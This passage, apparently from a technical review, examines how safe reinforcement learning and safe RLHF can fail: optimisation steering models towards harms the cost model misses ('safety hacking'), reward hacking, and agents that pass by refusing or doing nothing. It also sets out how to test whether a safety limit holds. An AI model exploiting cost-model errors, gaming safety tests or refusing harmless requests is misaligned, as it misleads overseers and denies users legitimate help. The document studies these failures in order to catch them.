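The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how large the effect can be. Treat the 9,828 answers as equally likely responses to one prompt, all with a measured cost of zero, and suppose that the harmful ones have a reward 3 points higher than the rest. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies their relative weight by $e^3 \approx 20$. Their share becomes

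$$\frac{28 \times 20.1}{28 \times 20.1 + 9{,}800} \approx 5.4\% ,$$

which is 19 times the original share, while the measured harm is still zero. With a lead of 5 points, it would be 30%. If the missed answers had a lower reward than the others, training would make them rarer, so the direction depends on how the errors of the cost model line up with the reward.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study the same effect when a system chooses among finished answers. The language model writes $N$ answers, a learned filter discards those it classifies as unsafe, and the user receives the remaining answer with the highest reward. The researchers call it safety hacking when that answer passes the filter but is in fact unsafe. If 1% of the model's answers pass the filter, are unsafe and have a higher reward than any safe answer,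 the chance of safety hacking is at least

$$1 - 0.99^N .$$

This is about 10% for 10 answers, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. If the share is $\varepsilon$ instead of 1%, about $3/\varepsilon$ answers are enough for a 95% chance, so even a filter with a tiny average error can fail almost every time if the system searches through enough answers. In the paper's experiments with language models, safety hacking became more common as $N$ grew, mainly because unsafe answers that had passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one.

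Keeping the final policy close to the original one limits the growth. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share among answers that pass the filter, before any selection by reward. Wachi and colleagues prove that the unsafe share after selection is at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C - 1)\,\kappa\,(1 - \kappa)} , \qquad C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} ,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original distribution of the answers that pass and $\pi$ is the distribution after selection. $C$ is 1 if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection concentrates on fewer answers. For a starting share of 0.285% and $C = 2$, the bound is 5.6%, however many answers the system draws. This is close to the 5.4% in the example above, so a moderate change to the policy is enough to do real damage. And even at $C = 1$, the original unsafe share remains.

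The paper does not study training with a multiplier, and most experiments on over-optimisation concern reward models. The nearest thing to a direct test of a cost model is Pandit and colleagues' human check of CS-RLHF. They trained a language model against their cost model and had it answer 1,000 prompts. The cost model passed 898 answers as safe, of which human experts judged 56, or 6%, unsafe. When the model trained with Safe RLHF answered the same prompts, the CS-RLHF cost model passed 786 answers, of which the experts judged 72, or 9%, unsafe. Training against this cost model therefore did not visibly raise the share of unsafe answers among those it passed, although the check covers only one amount of training.

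The same paper has weak evidence of the opposite on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which some harmless questions contain alarming words. The cost model scored 434 of the CS-RLHF language model's responses as correct, while people scored 416 as correct, a gap of 18. The gap was 12 for the Safe RLHF model, which had trained against a different cost model. The difference between the two gaps is small enough to be chance. A proper test would have people judge harm at many points during training, while the cost score keeps falling.

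### Fresh labels and better labels

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels after a round of training, because people can then judge the answers that training has made common. In the example of the 28 missed answers, labeling 100 random answers before the reward takes effect has a 25% chance of finding a harmful one that the cost model missed. After the share of these answers has grown to 5.4%, the chance is over 99%.

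Safe RLHF collected new labels in every round, but its results do not isolate their effect. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the effect of repeated rounds separately, though for reward models rather than cost models. In each of four rounds, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labelers and compared new answers from a much smaller language model. A small reward model then learned from those comparisons. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains faded after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained in every design after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only a sample of them. Restarting the language model from its original version in every round was most reliable, because models that carried on from the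 previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Cost models learn from similar comparisons, so they may follow the same pattern. But a small remaining error matters more when it hides dangerous instructions than when it slightly overstates an answer's helpfulness.

The other way to improve the labels is to change what they record. Pandit and colleagues did this by dropping rankings for their "semantic" cost model. Of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF language model, people judged at least 714 to be safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94. The new cost model passed 786, with about the same share of errors among the answers it passed. Its main advantage is therefore that it rejects fewer safe answers, and it is less clear that an answer it passes is more likely to be safe.

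The low figure of 94 is surprising because Dai and colleagues found that their unified cost model classified most of their final language model's answers as safe. Differences in the prompts and in how the two teams applied the score could each explain part of the gap.

Pandit and colleagues blame the false alarms partly on rankings. They argue that because five answers yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. Their argument does not fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison also includes the labels of both answers, so that with five answers each label counts four times. If the scores could take any value, the labels would keep every safe answer at or below zero. A real network can still score a safe answer above zero, but the number of comparisons does not explain why.

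### Allowing for error in the cost

A designer can also treat an uncertain cost as higher than its estimate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the equivalent for rewards, in which several reward models score each answer and training uses the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. With cost models, the cautious choice would be the highest score. This helps when the models' scores differ, as they often do for unfamiliar answers, but not when training on the same labels has led all the models to miss a harm. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also warns that too much pessimism makes good policies look bad, so that training excludes them.

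Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested pessimistic costs on control tasks. Their method, CAP, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and plans inside that model. Because the model may be wrong, CAP adds a penalty for uncertainty to each predicted cost:

$$\tilde{c}(s, a) = c(s, a) + \kappa\, u(s, a) , \qquad \kappa \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\bigr) ,$$

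where $u$ is large for actions the model knows little about, $J_c$ is the cost the agent incurs in the real environment, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The weight $\kappa$ adjusts in the same way as a Lagrange multiplier, but it controls how far the agent distrusts its own predictions.

For small environments, the researchers prove that a large enough penalty keeps every policy used in training within the limit, with high probability. For a grid with 64 cells, four moves, 30 rounds of training and a 5% chance of failure, the required penalty is about $10.3/\sqrt{n}$ for a move the agent has tried $n$ times, and a further factor usually makes it larger. Even after 100 tries, the agent would have to treat the move as about as bad as a guaranteed violation. The researchers acknowledge that such a penalty may leave no feasible policy, so in practice they use a smaller one and let $\kappa$ adjust.

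In 100 random gridworlds, none of the practical version's policies broke the limit during training, while fixed values of $\kappa$ led to violations. On a running task, CAP broke the limit in 1.7 of 100 episodes, while PPO-Lagrangian broke it in 108 of the 1,000 episodes it needed for a similar return. But on a harder racing task with camera images and a limit of zero, CAP broke the limit in 93 of 200 episodes.

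CAP corrects for errors in predicting what will happen, but it assumes that the environment then returns the true cost. If the designer assigned no cost to broken vases, CAP would predict with complete confidence that breaking one has zero cost.

A learned cost can also be too high. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) infer costs from feedback on stretches of behaviour, which takes less effort than judging every step. An evaluator marks a stretch as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and every state in the stretch inherits that label. The method then classifies a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. If a robot passes through a harmless corridor in ten stretches and hits something later in six of them, the method marks the corridor as unsafe.

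With accurate labels that cover every state, all the errors overestimate the cost, so a policy that meets the limit on the inferred cost also meets it on the true cost, but is more cautious than necessary. On a task in which a car drives in circles, where the bias was relatively large, the average return was 9.4, while the best run with the true cost reached 14.3. To correct the bias, Chirra and colleagues raised the limit by a constant, and the return improved as the constant grew. The policy is still guaranteed to meet the original limit on the true cost only if the constant is no larger than the bias, and nobody knows the size of the bias in advance. In all these experiments, the feedback came from a program with access to the true cost, so the results do not show how human mistakes would affect the method.

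### When circumstances change after training

A policy can satisfy a correct cost throughout training and still cause harm later. In Leike and colleagues' lava world environment, an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge. In the test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower than in training. An agent that reaches the goal earns 50 minus the number of steps, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. Some runs went straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

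A limit in training would not have prevented this. Most Lagrangian methods stop using the multiplier when training ends, so nothing corrects the agent if costs rise after deployment. Even a method that keeps updating the multiplier corrects the agent only after the harm has begun.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method for moving agents trained in simulation or on old data into the real world. SOOPER has a cautious fallback policy. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then handing over to the fallback. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback takes over at once. With a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 10, the agent may take the action if the estimate is 12 but not if it is 16.

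The researchers prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. It was safer than the methods they compared it with in simulations that included Safety Gym tasks, and they also ran it on a real robot. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the plausible models, that the fallback is safe under all of them, and that the cost function is given. SOOPER therefore protects against a shifted bridge if its models allow for one, but not against a kind of harm that appears only after deployment and that the cost function doesn't cover.

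### Do constraints only move the problem?

All this seems to support the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues replied in 2019 that agents can learn costs from people, just as they can learn rewards. They also conjectured that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s helps an agent learn from less data, and that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do.

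There is now some evidence for the second conjecture. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost while training the simple Point robot and used it, unchanged, to train the four-legged Doggo. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 40, Doggo had an average cost of 37 and a return of 1.20 when trained with the transferred cost, compared with 41 and 1.45 when trained with the true one. However, the conjecture is about new tasks, and this experiment changed only the robot.

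The first half of the reply is weaker than it looked in 2019. Learning the cost from people removes the need to write it by hand, but it introduces the errors described above, and optimisation can steer the agent towards them.

A better argument for constraints is that they protect against mistakes in the reward. Suppose somebody records the delivery agent's reward for the fast route as 100 instead of 10. With a fixed weight of 2 on cost, the agent scores $100 - 8 = 92$ for going fast and 6 for going slow, so it always goes fast. With a limit of 1, the multiplier rises to 23.5, where the two routes tie, and the best feasible policy goes fast only a quarter of the time. But if somebody records the fast route's cost as 0 instead of 4, the agent always goes fast under either method.

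Separating the cost from the reward prevents reward hacking, meaning high scores gained through harmful behaviour, only for harms that the cost measures correctly. Wendl and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that it prevents reward hacking in general. Somebody does still have to specify those harms, so the objection is partly right. But a limit still helps, because without one the designer has to get both the cost and its weight against every possible reward right.

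## Testing whether a limit holds

Anyone who has to accept or reject a trained agent needs evidence about that particular agent. Training logs are a poor substitute, because they mix the costs of many earlier policies, and training adapted the final policy to the same cost signal. A better procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the policy, including any settings that affect how it picks actions.
2. Before seeing any results, write down the limit, the confidence level and the number of test cases.
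3. Run the policy on fresh cases like those it will meet in use.
4. Measure harm in a way that training did not use.
5. Report the whole distribution of cost, and accept the policy only if an upper confidence bound is within the limit.
6. Check that the agent also does its job.

### Running the test

The settings in step 1 can greatly change the result. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. A mission counted as a violation if it lost a crewed aircraft, left one short of fuel or entered closed airspace, and the target was a violation rate of at most 5%. With PPO-Lagrangian, 12 of 3,000 test missions (0.4%) had a violation when the policy always gave its most probable plan. When it sampled plans according to their probabilities, as it had in training, 174 (5.8%)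 did. Operators of language models can similarly make the choice of tokens more or less random.

Fresh cases matter most when developers choose among several versions, because the one that looked safest may just have been lucky. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten-episode evaluations to select one saved version from each training run, then tests that version on 1,000 more episodes. Testing versions until one passes again allows an unsafe version to pass by luck. If 20 candidates are all just over the limit and each is tested at 95% confidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A developer who wants to test all 20 should divide the permitted 5% error by 20.

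If a robot's training used distance to obstacles, a force sensor could provide an independent measure of harm. For language models, the independent measure is usually human judgment. In the human check of CS-RLHF described earlier, about 6% of the answers that the cost model passed were unsafe, with a 95% upper bound of just under 8%.

The distribution of cost across episodes shows how often an agent exceeds the limit and by how much. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports results from 1,200 test episodes with PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated driving task. The mean cost was 36.1. About 79% of episodes stayed within the limit, but 13.2% had costs more than four times the limit, which is most of the episodes that exceeded it. A useful report gives the share of episodes over the limit, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes and the largest cost observed.

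### How many cases are enough

For a limit on mean cost, the usual one-sided upper bound is

$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the mean cost of $n$ test episodes, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ is about 1.66 for 95% confidence with 100 episodes.

Suppose 100 episodes have a mean cost of 23 and a standard deviation of 40. The bound is $23 + 1.66 \times 4 \approx 29.6$, so the policy fails the test for a limit of 25, though it may well be feasible. It would pass with about 1,083 episodes if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same.

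If the true mean is 23, however, a policy tested for exactly 1,083 episodes will fail about half the time, because its measured mean will be above 23. A 90% chance of passing takes about 3,400 episodes. Lowering the mean cost often takes less effort than testing for longer, since a policy with a measured mean of 18 would pass with about 90 episodes. This is another reason to train with a stricter limit than the real one.

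The formula assumes that the sample mean roughly follows a bell curve, which is doubtful when most of the cost comes from rare disasters. For example, a policy that costs 400 in 5.1% of episodes and 5 in the rest has a mean cost just over the limit of 25. About 11% of the time, a sample of 100 episodes will contain two or fewer of the 400-cost episodes, and the policy will pass. The test is supposed to wrongly accept such a policy at most 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without the bell-curve assumption, but the bound is very loose. If an episode can cost anything from 0 to 1,000, showing that a mean of 23 is within a limit of 25 takes about 375,000 episodes.

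It is often easier to limit the rate of violations. If $n$ independent cases contain none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

With 300 clean cases, the bound is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean cases, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The cases have to be independent, so ten answers to each of 30 prompts do not count as 300 cases. If the model's answers to each prompt are always much the same, they count as closer to 30 cases, and the bound is 9.5%.

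When a test records some violations, the Clopper–Pearson method sets the upper bound at the violation rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. Bagci and colleagues tested each policy on 200 missions in each of five scenarios. Ten violations in 200 missions is a measured rate of 5%, but the upper bound is within 5% only if there are four or fewer. A policy with a true rate of 3% would pass that test only 28% of the time. The test is strict because accepting an unsafe policy is normally worse than having to repeat a test.

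### HC-RLHF: a test built into training

In June 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduced HC-RLHF, which adds an acceptance test to Safe RLHF. It first splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. It then trains the language model against a pessimistic version of the limit:

$$\bar{C} + K s \le d , \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

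where $\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost model's scores, $B$ is the batch size, $n$ is the number of test prompts, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are the matching values of $t$. The first term of $K$ allows for noise in the batches, and the second for the margin that the later test will require. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

With $B = 128$, $n = 4{,}000$ and a permitted failure probability of 10%, $K$ is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the mean must be about 2.5 below the limit. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this margin as usual. The penalty includes the standard deviation, so it also discourages variation. With $K = 0.5$, lowering an answer's cost stops reducing the penalty once the cost is two standard deviations below the mean, so very safe answers can do less to offset unsafe ones.

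After training, the model answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If the upper confidence bound on their mean cost is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the trained model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. With 4,000 prompts and a cost standard deviation of 5, a mean about 0.1 below the limit is enough to pass.

The probability that HC-RLHF returns a model that breaks the limit is provably at most 10%. Among the models it does return, the unsafe share can be higher. If training produced only unsafe models, up to a tenth of them could pass the safety test, and every model returned would be unsafe.

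The experiments used three small open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. To measure the failure rate, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, each time with a resampled set of 1,000 training examples. No returned model broke the limit on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

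A second experiment, with Llama 3.2-3B, tested limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. A language model also compared the two Llama models' answers to 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons for helpfulness and lost 30. For harmlessness, it won 46 and lost 29. By this measure, the pessimistic limit did not make the model less helpful than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

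The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The test prompts are independent.
- Their mean cost roughly follows a bell curve, which is reasonable with 4,000 prompts unless very rare answers dominate the cost.
- Users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The researchers note that new jailbreaks or changes in language could weaken the guarantee.
- The cost model measures harm correctly.

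The last assumption is the weakest, because the test uses the same cost model as training. A limit of zero also has no fixed meaning, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that fix the scale in Safe RLHF. The statistical test is sound, but it would give better evidence about harm if people labelled the test answers.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

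A delivery robot that never leaves the depot can pass any test that measures only cost. On four tasks with the four-legged Doggo robot, Sikchi and colleagues found that none of the policies CPO used during training broke the limit, but its final return was at most 1.4% of unconstrained PPO's. Their own method, which started from a policy trained only to avoid cost, also never broke the limit during training, and its return was at most 1.2% of PPO's. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023), PPO-Lagrangian trained with a limit of zero also had few violations and a reward close to zero.

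An agent may stay inactive even when it could do the task safely. The planners in the study by Bagci and colleagues could always call off a mission, which broke no limit and earned a reward of about 0.34. In two of the five scenarios, unconstrained PPO sometimes found a plan that earned about 0.7 and had no violations in 200 tests. In 23 of 30 cases from those same scenarios, planners trained with five constrained methods mostly held the aircraft back. In two other cases, the aircraft went ahead on all 200 missions without a violation but destroyed no target. Counting cancelled missions would have missed that failure, so a test has to measure whether the agent achieves its purpose.

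A task can also be so easy that any agent would stay within the limit. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks. On two of them, even unconstrained PPO ended within the limit at the lowest difficulty. Running an unconstrained agent on the same cases shows whether the limit made any difference.

For a language model, the equivalent of staying at the depot is refusing to answer. In a study by Pandit and colleagues, Safe RLHF's own cost model passed 94 of the method's answers. An expert confirmed 86 of these as safe but found only 79 of the 86 helpful, so about 8% of the confirmed safe answers were unhelpful. This is not a refusal rate, because the count does not separate refusals from other unhelpful answers and covers only the few answers that a strict cost model had passed.

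A direct test would count how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as those in XSTest. The same statistics apply, so a developer could show with 95% confidence that the model refuses fewer than 5% of such questions if it refuses at most eight out of 300. The developer should run this test with the same settings as the harm test. Otherwise, the reported results could combine the safety of a cautious version with the helpfulness of a permissive one.

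### Violations during training

If an agent trains in the real world, accidents during training matter even if the final policy is safe. Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate, which averages cost over the whole of training, but they concede that a very long run can hide a bad start.

Tomilin and colleagues instead measure only the excess, as strong regret does, and scale it by the limit and the length of training:

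$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(0,\; C(t) - d\bigr)\, dt ,$$

where $C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ training steps. Suppose the limit is 25 and one run has a steady cost of 25, while another spends half its time at 0 and half at 50. Both have the same cost rate, but the cumulative violation is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. On a task in which a humanoid had to keep below a speed limit, every constrained method they examined met the limit at the end, but all except one had exceeded it during training. Their measure uses periodic evaluations of the policy, so it can still miss single bad episodes and anything that happened between evaluations.

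A third measure is how long violations last. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, take the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and divide it by the episode's length. They keep the highest value from each batch of episodes and average these values separately for each third of training. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but one has eight unsafe steps in a row and the other at most three. In a 50-step episode, these paths score 0.16 and 0.06.

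The best measure depends on the harm. Overheating gets worse the longer it lasts, so the longest run of violations matters. Three separate collisions may be worse than one long contact, so a count of collisions is better.

### Seeds, several limits and changed conditions

Testing one frozen policy doesn't show how the next policy from the same training method will behave. Tomilin and colleagues ran eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks to see how quickly the results settled as seeds were added. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

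Each time an agent is retrained, the new policy needs its own test. Even if five out of five retrained policies pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would fail is still 45%, and the runs by Spoor and colleagues varied a lot between seeds.

An agent with several limits should pass a separate test for each. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, reports overloads, voltage violations and shortfalls in reserve power as separate rates. Ganai and colleagues tested two simulated drones that had to fly through a narrow tunnel without hitting the walls or coming within 0.5 metres of each other. Preferably, the drones would also stay within 0.8 metres of each other for communication. They had to go through one at a time, so they broke the 0.8-metre limit for part of the flight, which a single total of violations would count the same as hitting a wall.

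A developer who accepts a policy only when it passes every test doesn't need to tighten the confidence level, because a policy that breaks any one limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. But good policies fail more often when they have to pass every test. With the test that Bagci and colleagues used, a policy with a true violation rate of 1% in all five scenarios would fail in at least one of them about 23% of the time.

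Testing each scenario separately is worth the extra effort. One CPO policy in the study violated the limit in 3.4% of all test missions, within the 5% target, but in 17% of the missions in one scenario. The planners had trained on all five scenarios, and the tests changed only details such as the positions of the air defences, so these results do not show how the planners would handle an unfamiliar kind of mission.

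Testing each kind of case separately also helps when conditions change. Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hostile ones. If 1% of prompts are hostile, the overall rate is about 0.7%. If the share of hostile prompts rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to 4.4%, although the model is the same. A random sample of 300 prompts taken when the share was 1% would probably contain only about three hostile ones.

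To test an agent in new conditions, a tester can change one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the floor surface or the language of the prompts. Ray and colleagues suggest two broader tests for agents that continue to learn. The first changes the safety requirements but not the task, to see how quickly the agent adapts. The second changes the task but not the requirements, to see whether the agent forgets them. No confidence bound covers conditions outside the test, so the operator also needs to keep measuring harm after deployment.

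### A checklist

| Test | False appearance of safety it would expose |
|---|---|
| Run the frozen policy on fresh cases | The average over training met the limit, but the final policy does not |
| Use the same settings as in deployment | The most probable action is safe, but the agent sometimes picks others |
| Measure harm with people or instruments that training did not use | The agent benefits from errors in the cost model |
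| Compare an upper confidence bound with the limit | A small sample happened to contain few failures |
| Choose one candidate before the test, or demand more confidence from each | The best of many candidates passed by luck |
| Report the share of cases over the limit, the worst tenth and the largest cost | Many cheap episodes hide a few disasters |
| Test each scenario or kind of prompt separately | Safe cases offset unsafe ones |
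| Test each limit separately | A low total hides a breach of the most serious limit |
| Measure success at the task, or refusals of harmless requests | The agent is safe only because it does nothing |
| Run an unconstrained agent on the same cases | The cases are so easy that any agent would pass |
| Record the excess cost and the longest violation during training | The final policy is safe, but training caused serious harm |
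| Retest after every retraining | One lucky seed made the method look reliable |
| Change the conditions one at a time | The agent is safe only in familiar conditions |
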